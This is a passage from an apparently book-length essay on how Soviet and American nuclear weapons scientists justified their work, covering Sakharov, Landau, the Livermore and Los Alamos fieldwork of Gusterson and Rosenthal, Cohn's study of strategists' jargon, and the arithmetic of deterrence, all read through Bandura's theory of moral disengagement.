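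Prisoners built the Installation's plants, roads and houses. Until 1953, Sakharov wrote, "long gray lines of men in quilted jackets" passed his curtained windows every morning with guard dogs behind them. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* quotes CIA documents reporting about 60,000 convict laborers at Chelyabinsk-40, another atomic site.

The scientists had not sentenced the labor camp prisoners and could not free them, so most of the responsibility lay with others. But Sakharov listed the victims of the camps among his reasons for working harder, so that the sacrifices "would not have been in vain." This made the harm to the prisoners part of the moral justification for the work. The reasoning is poor, because finishing a bomb does nothing for a dead prisoner, and the same argument would support finishing any project that had killed enough people.

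When Stalin died in March 1953, Sakharov wrote to his wife that he was thinking of the great man's humanity. He was soon embarrassed by the letter, because he had already known about the arrests, torture and deliberate starvation when he wrote it. Much later, he explained that because he had given so much to the cause, he had unwittingly been "creating an illusory world to justify myself," as he thought anyone else would have done. This explanation is close to Bandura's theory, and it implies that his commitment to the work came before some of the beliefs that justified it.

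### Landau, Kapitsa and the room to refuse

Lev Landau, one of the twentieth century's leading theoretical physicists, had spent a year in a secret police prison before the war. He had no faith in the Soviet state and worked on the bomb out of fear. A KGB report of December 1957, excerpted in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), quotes him calling himself "an educated slave." In another excerpt (Bukovsky Archive, 2016), he praises the Hungarians for rising in 1956 against their enslavers, "mainly against our clique."

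After Stalin died, Landau told a colleague that he was no longer afraid and would do no more of this work. His conduct suggests a counterpart to the revision test. Someone who says he took part only out of fear should stop once he is no longer afraid, and by most accounts Landau did. A 1957 KGB report still described him as carrying out assigned tasks in good faith, so he may not have withdrawn completely, though it is unclear from the report what those tasks were.

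Landau was a reluctant participant, but *L D Landau in the Soviet Atomic Project* (2008), a study of archive documents, finds that he made important contributions to reactor theory and to the calculations behind the first Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. Coercion may excuse him for giving Stalin those calculations.

Pyotr Kapitsa, a world-famous physicist, sat on the committee that directed the project under Beria. In the autumn of 1945 he wrote to Stalin asking to leave. He complained that Beria treated scientists with contempt, and he argued that the country should find its own, cheaper route to the bomb instead of copying the American one. He did not say that building a bomb was wrong. Stalin released him in December. Kapitsa lost his institute the next year and spent years doing experiments at his country house, but he stayed out of prison.

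| Scientist | What he declined | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Abram Ioffe, 1942 | Heading the project, on grounds of age | Igor Kurchatov, whom he had recommended, took the post |
| Kapitsa, 1945 | Serving under Beria | He lost his institute but stayed free |
| Sakharov, 1946 and 1947 | Two offers of bomb work | He went on with pure physics until 1948 |
| Sakharov, 1948 | Joining the Communist Party | Nothing |
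| Lev Altshuler, about 1950 | Endorsing the official attack on genetics | He nearly lost his post |
| Landau, 1953 | Further weapons work | He returned to theoretical physics |

Altshuler, who ran experiments with explosives at the Installation, survived because he was useful. Yuli Khariton, the laboratory's scientific director, telephoned Beria on his behalf. According to Khariton, Beria asked only whether he needed Altshuler very much. Altshuler despised the regime's dogmas but remembered the bomb as necessary to restore the balance with the United States.

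Scientists had some room to refuse, but mostly if the state needed them or they were internationally known. The list is also biased toward refusals that ended well, because a young engineer who was sent to a camp for refusing would be much less likely to appear in anyone's recollections. Kapitsa's success in 1945 did not make Landau's fear unreasonable, since Landau, unlike Kapitsa, had already been in prison.

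### The 1955 test and Marshal Nedelin

On 22 November 1955 a bomber dropped a new kind of hydrogen bomb over the steppe in Kazakhstan. It yielded 1.6 megatons, and the designers could scale the principle up almost without limit. Sakharov watched from a town tens of miles away. His colleague Yakov Zeldovich ran up to him, shouting that everything had worked, and hugged him.

The air was warmer higher up that day, which bent the shock wave back toward the ground. The wave collapsed a trench on a group of soldiers and killed one who was in his first year of service. In a settlement that the planners had thought safe, people had gone outside to look at the cloud, leaving a two-year-old girl in their shelter. The shelter collapsed and killed her. Sakharov thought that more experienced scientists would have postponed the test.

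Sakharov wrote that he did not hold himself personally responsible for the two deaths, "but I could not escape a feeling of complicity." The planning had involved meteorologists, generals and hundreds of engineers, so conditions were ideal for diffusion of responsibility. He accepted that many people had a part in the deaths and counted himself among them. He knew of the deaths from accident reports and, unlike Hahn, had not watched anyone die.

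At the banquet that evening, Sakharov gave the first toast, hoping that their devices would always explode as successfully, "but always over test sites and never over cities." Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the military director of the tests, replied with an obscene joke in which an old man prays to be hardened and guided, and his wife tells him to pray only for hardness, since she can do the guiding. Sakharov felt "lashed by a whip." He understood Nedelin to mean that scientists would make the weapon and that party leaders and generals would decide what to do with it.

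Sakharov wrote that he already knew this but had not felt it before. Strangely, the joke undid his displacement of responsibility even though Nedelin was offering to relieve him of responsibility. Teller in 1945 and Fieser in 1973 welcomed the same arrangement, in which scientists invent weapons and others decide how to use them. That arrangement is comforting as long as scientists can imagine that the others will take the decision seriously, but Nedelin had made a dirty joke of it.

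### Ten thousand people per megaton

Sakharov next worked out how many people the tests themselves were harming. *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects* (Sakharov, 1990), an English version of the article he published in the Soviet Union in June 1958, is about carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that nuclear explosions create in the air. Carbon-14 circulates through the air, oceans and living things for thousands of years, so it enters the tissue of one generation after another. Sakharov assumed that even the smallest dose can do harm, and therefore that the number of victims depends only on the total dose to humanity.

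By his estimate, a one-megaton explosion would eventually expose people to 0.00075 roentgen each. He expected an average population of 30 billion over the next few thousand years, and he put the chance of serious harm at 3 in 10,000 per roentgen:

30,000,000,000 × 0.00075 × 0.0003 ≈ 6,700 people.

Andrei Sakharov's rounded figures gave 6,600 victims per megaton from radioactive carbon. Radioactive strontium and cesium raised the total to about 10,000 per megaton, so the 50 megatons already tested would harm about 500,000 people. The victims included people with hereditary diseases as well as those who would die early, although in his memoirs he wrote of 10,000 lives. The physicist Frank von Hippel checked the figures in 1990 and found that the total agreed well with a modern estimate, because Sakharov's dose was somewhat too high and his risk somewhat too low, and the two errors offset each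 other.

For any one person, the added risk from a megaton of nuclear testing was less than 1 in 4 million, which makes the harm easy to ignore. Sakharov overcame this distortion of consequences by multiplying the risk by the number of people exposed. He also rejected two comparisons that made the tests look harmless. When people pointed out that cosmic rays deliver larger doses, he replied that the two world wars had added less than 10% to the century's death rate, and this did not make war normal. When others compared fallout to car accidents, he replied that cars raise living standards and that careless drivers answer to the law. Sakharov thought the tests were a moral problem because no death could ever be traced to a particular test and because future generations were defenseless. The same year, Teller published a book comparing fallout with cigarettes and sedentary jobs.

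The article did not yet put Sakharov in conflict with his government. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had just suspended testing and approved a popular version of the article for readers abroad. It suited his propaganda against the Americans, who were still testing, but few foreign readers noticed it. A scientist inclined to attribution of blame could have stopped there. But when Khrushchev decided to resume testing later that year, Sakharov applied the same figures to his own country. That September, according to a page of the memoirs reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Both Russia and the US need simulation* (2023), he proposed to Kurchatov a way to stop the tests and keep the weapons. The country should wait a year, redesign its new devices so that it could deploy them untested, and replace explosions with computing and laboratory experiments. Kurchatov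 flew to the Crimea to present the plan to Khrushchev, who rejected it.

### Obeying after he knew

In July 1961 Khrushchev announced another round of tests, and Sakharov passed him a note of protest at the meeting. Over dinner Khrushchev lectured him for half an hour. "Leave politics to us – we're the specialists," he said. "You make your bombs and test them." The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* says that Sakharov was the only one to object openly, but that he then took part in the preparations, partly because he trusted Khrushchev too much.

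That October his team exploded the largest bomb in history, with a force of more than 57 megatons. Sakharov had halved its power to reduce the fallout. Even so, by his own figure of 6,600 people per megaton, the radioactive carbon alone would eventually harm about 380,000 people. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, told the Luxembourg Forum that colleagues said Sakharov was as excited as a child after the explosion, and that a little later he remarked that this power "was given to us instead of reason."

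Sakharov also wrote that he thought up a giant nuclear torpedo for destroying ports, and was ashamed when an admiral reacted with disgust. The American Institute of Physics' *More on Sakharov's World as a Weapons Maker* cautions that the story appears only in his memoirs and that Stalin had endorsed such a torpedo in 1952. Still, it would be odd for him to invent a story that reflects badly on him. In 1961 he could calculate the victims of a test to the nearest thousand while planning a weapon to destroy whole cities, so his moral judgment had returned for only some parts of the work.

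The following year two rival laboratories prepared to test nearly identical warheads. Sakharov offered to withdraw his own laboratory's device, appealed to the minister and telephoned Khrushchev. The minister secretly moved the second test forward by several hours so that Sakharov could not interfere. Sakharov put his face down on his desk and wept. "You can't sit on two chairs at once," he later wrote. He had believed that he could restrain the project by staying inside it, which is another moral justification, and that day he saw how little influence staying had given him. He did succeed in 1963, when he passed on a colleague's proposal to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and Khrushchev took it up in the treaty signed that August.

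Bandura's distinction between a mission and its execution fits Sakharov better than it fits most other weapons scientists. Designing a warhead normally harms nobody at the time, but testing warheads in the atmosphere did, so he could condemn the tests and still believe in the mission. He stayed at the Installation until 1968, when officials removed him from secret work over an essay on peace and intellectual freedom.

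### Parity after second thoughts

Sakharov never gave up his original reason for doing the work. In his last interview, which Ilkaev quotes, he said that the scientists had regarded it as practically "a war for peace." He added that he had since reconsidered a great deal but did not repent of the early period. He was more cautious in his memoirs, writing that the balance of terror "may have helped" to prevent a third world war, "but I am not at all sure of this."

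Forty years without nuclear war cannot show whether nuclear parity kept the world safe or the world was lucky. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for forty years would have been about 67%. At 2% a year, it would still have been about 45%. Ilkaev nevertheless writes that the weapons made a third world war impossible. Deterrence also became a working ethic in American laboratories. Khariton, who directed the Soviet laboratory for more than four decades, wrote near the end of his life that he was no longer sure humanity was mature enough to possess nuclear energy.

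Parity is also a vague goal. Ilkaev dates it to the 1955 bomb, while Holloway sees it taking shape only in the late 1960s, so a scientist who wanted to continue could always decide that his side had not yet reached it. *Patriotic Work*, the London Review of Books' hostile review of the memoirs, describes Sakharov's hosts at a 1962 Kremlin banquet thanking him for work that "was helping to prevent a new war." By then he was designing far more than deterrence required. Parity may justify his work in 1948, but not a redundant warhead or a torpedo for flooding ports.

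In 1967, Sakharov urged the Soviet leadership to accept an American proposal that both countries give up defenses against ballistic missiles. He argued that such defenses could upset the balance by letting one side imagine it might win. The authorities refused his request to make this argument in a newspaper. His position is the best evidence that parity was more than an excuse, because someone who only wanted to feel better about building weapons would have no reason to use the principle to argue against building one.

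None of this shows that he had weighed the matter at the start. In those years, the question of whether the work would keep the peace "didn't even arise." He may have been right about parity in 1948, but he hadn't examined the belief then, and it helped him not to think about the men walking past his window.

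## American nuclear weapons laboratories in the Cold War

Sakharov explained his weapons work after leaving it and turning against the government that ordered it. Late in the Cold War, two American researchers questioned nuclear weapons scientists who were still doing the work. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied California's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons. The political scientist Debra Rosenthal interviewed staff at Los Alamos and at Sandia, a laboratory in Albuquerque that turned nuclear components into finished weapons. These scientists did not know how the Cold War would end, so hindsight distorts their testimony less than it distorts most memoirs. But they were describing secret work to outsiders, and many outsiders condemned it.

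### Gusterson's fieldwork at Livermore

Gusterson had campaigned for a freeze on nuclear weapons and had bad dreams about nuclear war. In a newspaper interview, *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists* (Dreifus, 2002), he said he once debated a Livermore designer at a high school and was shocked to find he liked him. In 1987 he moved to the town of Livermore to study the designer's colleagues. Because he had no security clearance, he could enter only the laboratory's cafeteria and couldn't watch anyone work.

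In a public talk, *Who Are Nuclear Weapons Scientists?*, Gusterson describes how he got to know laboratory employees. A student introduced him to the student's father, a weapons scientist, who spent three hours telling his life story and gave Gusterson the names of five colleagues. They referred him to others, and he soon had dozens of people to interview. He also lived with laboratory employees in three successive houses, went to church on Sundays, spent a lot of time in bars and played on teams in the laboratory's sports league.

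He had expected right-wing Republicans, but more of the scientists he met were liberals than conservatives. Some had protested against the Vietnam War or worked for civil rights. About 70% were active Christians, mostly in mainstream denominations. This figure may be too high for the laboratory as a whole, because he met many of his subjects at church and others through friends of friends. Whatever the exact share, a number of liberals and churchgoers designed hydrogen bombs.

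When Gusterson asked weapons scientists why they had taken the job, they talked mostly about the relaxed atmosphere, the teamwork and the equipment. The physics also attracted them. When he asked what the weapons were for, most said that nuclear weapons simply forced countries to behave themselves, and this belief in deterrence made the work acceptable to them. Few were passionate anticommunists, although his first contact, who had escaped from North Korea as a young man, wanted to help in the struggle against communism.

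One physicist had demonstrated against the Vietnam War as a graduate student and finished his degree when jobs were scarce. He reasoned that any conventional weapons he designed would kill people, but that nuclear weapons would save lives by strengthening deterrence. Another told Gusterson that working on conventional weapons would be immoral. Several compared their work favorably with napalm and land mines. These advantageous comparisons are unusual because the speakers considered their own weapon more moral even though it could destroy a city.

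A warhead designer whom Gusterson called Sylvia had thought about Hiroshima more than most of her colleagues, according to McMaster University teaching material that summarizes his portrait of her. She was Japanese-American, and her aunt had witnessed the bombing and suffered radiation sickness, so it is hard to argue that Sylvia did not know what a nuclear weapon does to people. She told Gusterson, "I think I'm protecting children," and said that she had joined the laboratory partly because she was afraid of big weapons and wanted to see for herself what was going on.

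### Clearance, secrecy and tests

New employees needed a security clearance, called a Q clearance, before they could do classified work, and government investigators examined their lives. Gusterson treats this investigation as a rite of passage in his 1996 book *Nuclear Rites*, according to Yee's (1998) review of the same title. A passage from the book in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Working with Secrets* says the secrecy that followed made the scientists a privileged but somewhat isolated elite, encouraged loyalty to the group and taught them to monitor themselves.

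Secrecy extended to the scientists' families. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997), another review of the book, mentions a woman who learned what her husband's project was only when she sat in on his interview. It adds that some scientists avoided behavior that might look suspect, such as attending peace activists' meetings. These scientists therefore had less chance to hear objections from people they might have come to like, as Gusterson had come to like the designer he debated.

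Secrecy also made leaving more difficult, because scientists could not list classified projects on a public résumé. One man told Rosenthal, "The longer you stay in weapons work, the harder it is to leave." This difficulty gives scientists a practical motive to keep believing in the work, in addition to any conviction they hold and whether or not a rival exists.

The laboratory's main product was the nuclear test. Designers competed for a place on the test schedule, and a senior designer might spend 18 months preparing for one explosion. Gusterson told the antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott that in the last weeks designers might work 70 or 80 hours a week and sleep on cots in their offices. By the late 1980s a test could cost $50 million. Because the bomb went off deep underground, scientists followed the test by watching needles flicker in a control room.

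In Gusterson's interpretation, scientists learned to trust the weapons through the tests. A designer predicted what the bomb would do, saw the prediction come true and concluded that people could control it. MIT Technology Review quotes Gusterson's description of a test as a "symbolic simulation" of deterrence. But a successful test in Nevada is weak evidence that deterrence works, because it shows only that a bomb explodes when its designers want it to, and deterrence depends on political leaders choosing not to explode it.

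Tests also gave the staff a deadline. According to Rosenthal in the Los Alamos Study Group's *Work Atmosphere*, the designers' cardinal rule was "Don't Slip a Shot," which meant never delaying a planned test. She thought they were imitating the urgency of the Manhattan Project without a war to justify it. During what he believed was a race, Feynman had forgotten why he joined that project, and a bureaucratic schedule could absorb Cold War designers just as much.

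Gusterson contrasted three older scientists who had watched nuclear explosions above ground. One called the blast "interesting" and a spectacular result. Another called it stunning but spoke of a "very heavy feeling" and continuing misgivings. The third was so frightened that he urinated in his pants, and he eventually stopped working on weapons. Three men chosen to illustrate a point can't establish a pattern, and the third had seen a smaller explosion than the other two. But his fear led him to change his conduct, whereas Hahn's shame at the sight of dying Russians did not. After testing moved underground, new designers could spend a whole career without watching an explosion.

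Over time, Gusterson came to share the scientists' ease with the bomb, and his nightmares stopped. He had never built a weapon, so he had no guilt to escape. His loss of fear suggests that living among people who are calm about a danger can make a person calm about it, even without a need for self-justification.

### Denial or a different ethic

Gusterson objected to psychological explanations of weapons scientists' behavior. Critics of the arms race often said that the scientists were in denial, that they knew the horror of their work but kept it out of mind. Gusterson thought the scientists held a coherent ethic that others rejected. Broadly, they believed that nuclear weapons prevent large wars, that deterrence requires reliable weapons, and that stable Western governments can be trusted with them. Critics may dispute each of these beliefs, but it doesn't follow that someone who accepts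 them is in denial.

Gusterson also argues, in a passage from his book printed by the Los Alamos Study Group, that the laboratory "molds their fears, their joys, and their excitements" and turns these feelings to the service of deterrence. On this account, the scientists' original fear is gone and they have learned at the laboratory to feel differently, whereas denial would imply that they still have the fear and are suppressing it.

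In *The Genocidal Mentality* (1990), the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton and the sociologist Eric Markusen compared people who worked on nuclear weapons with those who carried out the Nazi genocide. They argued that both groups relied on psychic numbing, a reduced capacity to feel, and on doubling, in which a person forms a second self that does the work while the ordinary self remains decent at home. They did not claim that the two groups were morally equal. Lifton also regarded the belief that nobody would ever use the weapons as a form of denial.

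In Bandura's theory, the same person can hold one set of standards and fail to apply them at work, without needing a second self. The theory is also compatible with part of Gusterson's claim, since Bandura thought that people could be sincerely committed to a mission and morally disengaged while carrying it out. Scientists with a coherent ethic of deterrence might still avoid thinking about burned bodies. Most of the scientists Gusterson interviewed mentioned the human effects of their bombs only in passing, and he wrote that they had turned the body into "a set of components" acted on by blast and glass.

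Gusterson was somewhat inconsistent about denial. He told Caldicott in 2008 that designers used birth metaphors for their work, perhaps to say that they were on the side of life, and that one could see this as a form of denial. The designers told him that people describe any creative work that way.

Donald King, a laboratory administrator who quit and joined the antinuclear movement, gave a simpler account in a statement that Gusterson quotes. King said that most employees had taken the job, as he had, because they needed work and the pay was good. He believed most had never thought much about whether the work was moral. King had worked inside the laboratory, which Gusterson could not do. But he was reporting an impression, and someone who leaves on principle may underestimate how much those who stay have thought about the question.

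Rosenthal wrote that among scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, the ethics of their own work "was never a topic of conversation," and she criticized them for justifying the work with patriotic platitudes. Gusterson found something similar at Livermore. Scientist after scientist told him that he was lucky to be talking to them, because they thought about the ethics of their work and their colleagues did not. They could not all have been right about their colleagues, and Gusterson concluded that people thought about ethics individually but that the laboratory gave them no place to discuss it together.

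Both researchers could therefore be right about what they observed. A laboratory where nobody talks about ethics may still employ many people who think about it, and each may believe he is the only one. At Los Alamos in 1945, the cover story about Rotblat's departure kept Wilson from learning that a colleague shared his later doubts. At Livermore, ordinary reticence seems to have kept colleagues from learning of each other's doubts in much the same way.

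### What Rosenthal's interviews contain

Some of the people Rosenthal interviewed had moral worries and had tried to settle them. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Personal Ambivalence* reprints her conversation with an engineer at Los Alamos who had been a little worried that her work could kill people. The engineer got over this worry by reflecting that the Russians and Chinese were "going full tilt" and did not have her Christian ethics. She added that the work had to be done, so she might as well do it and make sure it was done right.

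She used most of the rival-threat narrative, saying that other countries were building weapons, that they were morally worse, and that the weapons would exist whatever she did. The first claim was true. She then said this was "probably a cop-out" and that she remembered thinking so at the time, but recognizing the excuse had not stopped her. Asked about conflicts with her religion, she said that she saw none, but that perhaps this was because she didn't think about them very deeply.

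Other employees disagreed about whether they worked on weapons. Three people in one small group at Sandia ran the same mostly unclassified shock-wave tests. The technician thought they spent three-quarters of their time on weapons, a recently hired physicist guessed 5%, and an older colleague insisted that it was all basic research. A building maintenance supervisor at Los Alamos called himself a weapons worker because his job kept the laboratory running.

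These answers show how readily the division of labor allows diffusion of responsibility. One engineer pointed out that the man who delivered the mail was also responsible. He was right, in a way, but if responsibility extends to the mailman, a designer can regard his own share as very small. Another engineer said he could make "other people" feel better by telling them that most of his components made the weapons safer, though Rosenthal notes that he did not say who these people were.

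For a young physicist named Jerry, self-sanctions depended on how near the harm felt. To get funding at Los Alamos, he had to explain how his research served weapons, which bothered him. At Sandia his managers did the explaining, and he had fewer qualms about working on radiation-resistant microchips that he knew were used in weapons. He still doubted that he could join a design group, because it seemed too close to pulling the trigger. "Intellectually, I don't think there is a difference," he said, but he felt that somehow there was a moral one.

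One young engineer turned down what he called a dream job at Sandia after concluding that his research there would be used in bombs. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, chose these passages, so they may overrepresent uneasy employees. Kirkus Reviews describes a more contented designer in Rosenthal's book, who said stars and bombs were much alike but "you don't get to design a star."

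Paul Brown, a Livermore scientist, argued in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (Brown, 1989) that his colleagues thought about nuclear policy far more than the public did and constantly debated it. He wrote that protesters at the gates made him consider the ethics more thoroughly, which reinforced his convictions. He also described a series of meetings between scientists, academics and clergy, which began after Catholic employees approached the local bishop. Nearly 100 people attended the seventh meeting, including some from outside Livermore, so at most about 1% of the laboratory's more than 8,000 employees were there.

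The meetings disprove any claim that weapons scientists never discussed ethics together, though Rosenthal was writing about other laboratories. They also fit Gusterson's view that the laboratory made little room for such discussion, since a bishop had to provide it.

### Evidence that could decide between them

Interviews can't show what people thought before the interviewer asked. An anonymous survey could ask each scientist how often he thought about the morality of the work and how often he believed his colleagues did. If most said they thought about it often but assumed their colleagues rarely did, Gusterson would be right about the individuals and Rosenthal about their conversations. If most said they seldom thought about it, King would be right. Diaries and letters would be better evidence still, since nobody had asked their writers for a moral opinion.

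To tell whether weapons scientists are in denial or have learned an ethic, researchers would need to follow them from before they joined the laboratories. Lifton and Markusen's theory implies that the old fear persists and should return under pressure, perhaps as distress when a scientist has to describe victims in detail. If Gusterson is right, a scientist like Sylvia should be able to describe Hiroshima fully and still explain calmly why she does the work. Calmness alone would not show which theory is right, because numbing also makes people calm. When Gusterson asked scientists whether they had nightmares about nuclear war, they said of course not, which is consistent with either theory.

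Doubling is particularly hard to detect in a secret laboratory, because a designer who never mentions his work at home might have two selves or might only be obeying secrecy laws. Researchers could compare weapons designers with people who do secret work that harms nobody. If both groups were equally divided between home and office, secrecy would explain the division.

An ethic should also sometimes restrain the people who hold it, and some evidence supports Gusterson on this point. Brown wrote that missiles with several independently aimed warheads had made the nuclear balance less stable, and that scientists had a duty to speak out about such dangers. While Livermore was developing the warhead for the MX missile, its own analysts concluded that every proposed way of basing the missile was flawed. Its experts also publicly disputed the Reagan administration's claim that the Soviet Union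 was probably violating a treaty limit on underground tests. In doing so, they made the Soviet Union look less threatening than their government wanted. But none of this required Livermore to stop designing weapons, so the ethic restrained particular projects more than weapons work as a whole.

The scientists did not apply the argument for deterrence evenly to other countries. If nuclear weapons make governments behave, they should do so in Iran as well as in the United States, but most of Gusterson's subjects thought that non-Western countries lacked the stability and rationality to be trusted with such weapons. That worry could be reasonable about a particular government, but as a belief about non-Western countries in general it comes close to dehumanization, and Gusterson called it casual racism. One well-educated designer also told him that the United States had no treaty obligation to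 work toward ending the arms race. Gusterson mailed him a copy of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains that obligation.

Even perfect evidence about the scientists' state of mind would not settle whether they should have done the work. The reviewer for MIT Technology Review complained that Gusterson confused respecting people's stories with giving up moral judgment. Dahl and Waltzer object to Bandura for the opposite reason, arguing that calling people disengaged assumes a moral judgment that psychology can't supply.

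### The language of nuclear strategists

Carol Cohn studied nuclear strategists much as Gusterson studied weapons designers. In the summer of 1984 she attended a workshop on nuclear weapons and strategy as one of 48 college teachers, then spent a year at a university center among civilians she called defense intellectuals. They moved between universities, think tanks and government, and worked out how the country should threaten, deter or fight a nuclear war. Like Gusterson, she liked many of the people whose work appalled her, as she describes in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987).

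Many of the weapons scientists' terms were euphemisms of the kind Bandura describes. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities, and "collateral damage" meant dead people. A "clean bomb" released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation, which made killing by blast sound clean. A "surgically clean strike" was supposed to destroy an enemy's weapons or command centers without much other harm, but official estimates of the deaths from such an attack ranged from 2 million to 50 million.

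Cohn came to think that replacing euphemisms with honest words would not help much, because the underlying reasoning was also about weapons rather than people. She quoted an argument about a world in which each missile carries one warhead and it takes two warheads to destroy an enemy missile. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles. An attacker who fires all of them destroys 500 and has none left, while the victim still has 500. Its conclusion was that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed," even though a thousand nuclear explosions would have devastated the victim's country and the attacker's would be untouched.

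An analyst who wants to prevent a first strike has to know whether a government might see an advantage in one, and counting surviving missiles is one legitimate way to estimate that. If each missile carried ten warheads, one missile could destroy five, which is a reason to avoid building such missiles. An analyst can leave the dead out of this calculation for the same reason that Fieser could leave them out of his count of fires. The calculation becomes a problem when people talk about nothing else. Strategists told Cohn that human questions were separate and outside their expertise.

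Cohn found the acronyms fun to say, and nuclear war frightened her less as she became more fluent in the language. The men talked to her at length when she used the jargon but treated her as ignorant or simple-minded when she tried plain English. In the jargon, however, she could no longer express her own concerns. The word "peace" marked a speaker as a naive activist, and the nearest expert term was "strategic stability." She could go for days talking about nuclear weapons "without once thinking about the people who would be incinerated by them."

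The change Cohn described goes beyond ordinary euphemistic labeling. The Los Alamos scientists who said "gadget" could still write "weapon" when they argued about morality. Cohn had learned a language in which the harm was hardly ever the subject, so euphemism became distortion of consequences. Her testimony is more persuasive because she arrived as an opponent and was on guard against the change, but it is one person's account, and other newcomers may have reacted differently or left.

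Cohn also noticed that because strategists could not be certain what the Soviet Union intended, they planned for whatever it was able to do. She thought that people who plan this way soon assume that the enemy means to do everything it can. Groves had reasoned similarly about German physicists, but he was waiting for intelligence that could prove him wrong. Planning based on capabilities alone does not take into account evidence that the enemy's intentions are peaceful.

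Cohn studied strategists because they supplied the theory that explained why the country needed nuclear weapons. Designers could use that theory without having developed it, and could spend their days working on plutonium and computer codes, so her findings do not necessarily apply to them. Gusterson supplied some evidence that designers spoke similarly. They called the bomb a "device" and, like the strategists, said "collateral damage." But Cohn suspected that the strategists' language mostly justified decisions that governments had made for other reasons. If so, the language may have done more to keep people comfortable than to determine what they built.

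In *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals Revisited*, Colleen Larkin (2025), who studies nuclear strategy, largely confirms Cohn's account of learning the language of nuclear strategy. Larkin first read Cohn as an undergraduate and took the difficult vocabulary partly as a dare. Years later she noticed her own frustration with newcomers who recoiled from the jargon, though she thinks recoiling is probably the most normal response. She has also become more sympathetic to policymakers, whom she sees as ordinary people dealing with an extraordinary technology, and thinks specialists probably need some mental distance to do the work.

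Larkin asks whether sanitized language might make leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons, but leaves the question to future research. She also reports seeing nuclear policy professionals nearly get into a fistfight over the morality of civilian deaths in a "limited" nuclear war, which suggests that the language had not morally disengaged all of them.

### A weapon that nobody is supposed to use

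*At Peace With The Bomb*, an article by a weapons establishment insider, reports that "We work on nuclear weapons so that they will never be used" was a common saying at Livermore and Los Alamos. Most staff thought this was enough to justify their careers. When Gusterson asked scientists whether anyone would ever use the weapons they worked on, they said, "No, of course not."

Most moral justifications, such as Haber's defense of gas warfare, admit some harm and claim that a greater good outweighs it. A justification based on deterrence need not admit any harm. If the weapon succeeds only when nobody uses it, a scientist who expects it to succeed can count the harm as zero.

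The arithmetic is simple. Let D be the number of people a nuclear war would kill and q the chance that it happens. The expected number of deaths is

q × D.

A scientist who believes there is no chance that a weapon will be used can describe the horrors of nuclear war in full and still feel that his work harms nobody. This differs from the usual distortion of consequences, in which people play down the damage a weapon would do. The distortion here, if there is one, is in his estimate of the chance that the weapon will be used.

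The comparison with napalm also depends on q, the chance of nuclear war. If a conventional weapon will certainly kill 1,000 people and a nuclear war would kill 100 million, the expected deaths are equal when q is 1 in 100,000. Above that chance, designing the nuclear weapon is more dangerous, unless the designer also counts the lives that deterrence saves.

A weapons scientist may be entitled to count the lives saved by deterrence. Suppose that without nuclear weapons there would be a 20% chance of a conventional war that killed 50 million people, for an expected loss of 10 million. Suppose also that nuclear weapons remove that risk but create a 1% chance of a war that kills 100 million, for an expected loss of 1 million. Nuclear weapons would then save 9 million lives on average. If the chance of nuclear war were 10%, they would save none on average, and above 10% they would increase expected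 deaths. These numbers are invented, but they show that a defense of deterrence can succeed without assuming that nuclear war is impossible. The defense still depends on how likely nuclear war is, and a scientist who believes the weapons will never be used can stop thinking about that probability.

Deterrence theory gives a reason to doubt that q can be zero. Brown quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who pointed out that nuclear weapons deter nobody if there is no possibility of their use, or if people believe there is none. A scientist could reply that the enemy only has to believe use is possible, but the country would then be bluffing and would risk exposure, as Kavka described. Weapons kept ready for deterrence can also be set off by accident or misjudgment.

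Brown expressed this only as a hope, describing the weapons as "hopefully never used", and wrote that their use could affect the survival of civilization. He accepted that deterrence carried risks and argued that better weapons reduced them. That is moral reasoning about consequences, whether or not it is correct. The scientists who told Gusterson "of course not" may have meant the same thing and answered briefly, so their words alone don't prove distortion. Asking them for a percentage could have shown what they meant.

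Brown's argument was weaker when he wrote that each year without a major war added to the evidence that deterrence was working. Each year added only a little, because four decades of peace would be fairly likely even if the risk of major war were 1% a year.

Deterrence also left the designers with almost no victims to think about. Sakharov had calculated how many people his tests would harm, but American tests had since moved underground, where they released far less radiation into the air. A designer at Livermore in 1987 could believe that his tests harmed nobody and that nobody would fire his weapons. He might then have nothing to feel guilty about, so his self-sanctions would not operate.

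Even if deterrence works, it doesn't justify every new weapon. Brown cited Robert McNamara, a former secretary of defense, who thought a few hundred warheads, 500 at most, would be enough. Brown preferred what he called dynamic deterrence, which requires continuous modernization because the rival keeps changing. Designers would at some point have finished the work McNamara's version required, but Brown's would give them more to do for as long as there was a rival.

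The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the United States stopped nuclear testing the next year. The threat had shrunk, but Russia kept its weapons, so scientists could reasonably decide that their work was still needed for deterrence. The laboratories had argued in the 1980s that they could not vouch for aging weapons without tests. In May 1993, one of their directors volunteered at a meeting with the secretary of energy that they could manage without tests if they received the same resources as before. Gusterson tells this story in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. The resulting program of simulations and experiments began at $4.5 billion a year and later grew to more than $8 billion.

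New lasers and supercomputers may have made tests less necessary, but the laboratories offered to change their position before they had most of that equipment. This suggests that their earlier certainty came partly from their own interests. Individual designers seem to have grieved more for the tests than for the lost rival. One put a sign on his office door that read "Will work for food." According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, Gusterson thought the designers' greatest fear was disappearing as a community.

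## The secret Soviet biological weapons program

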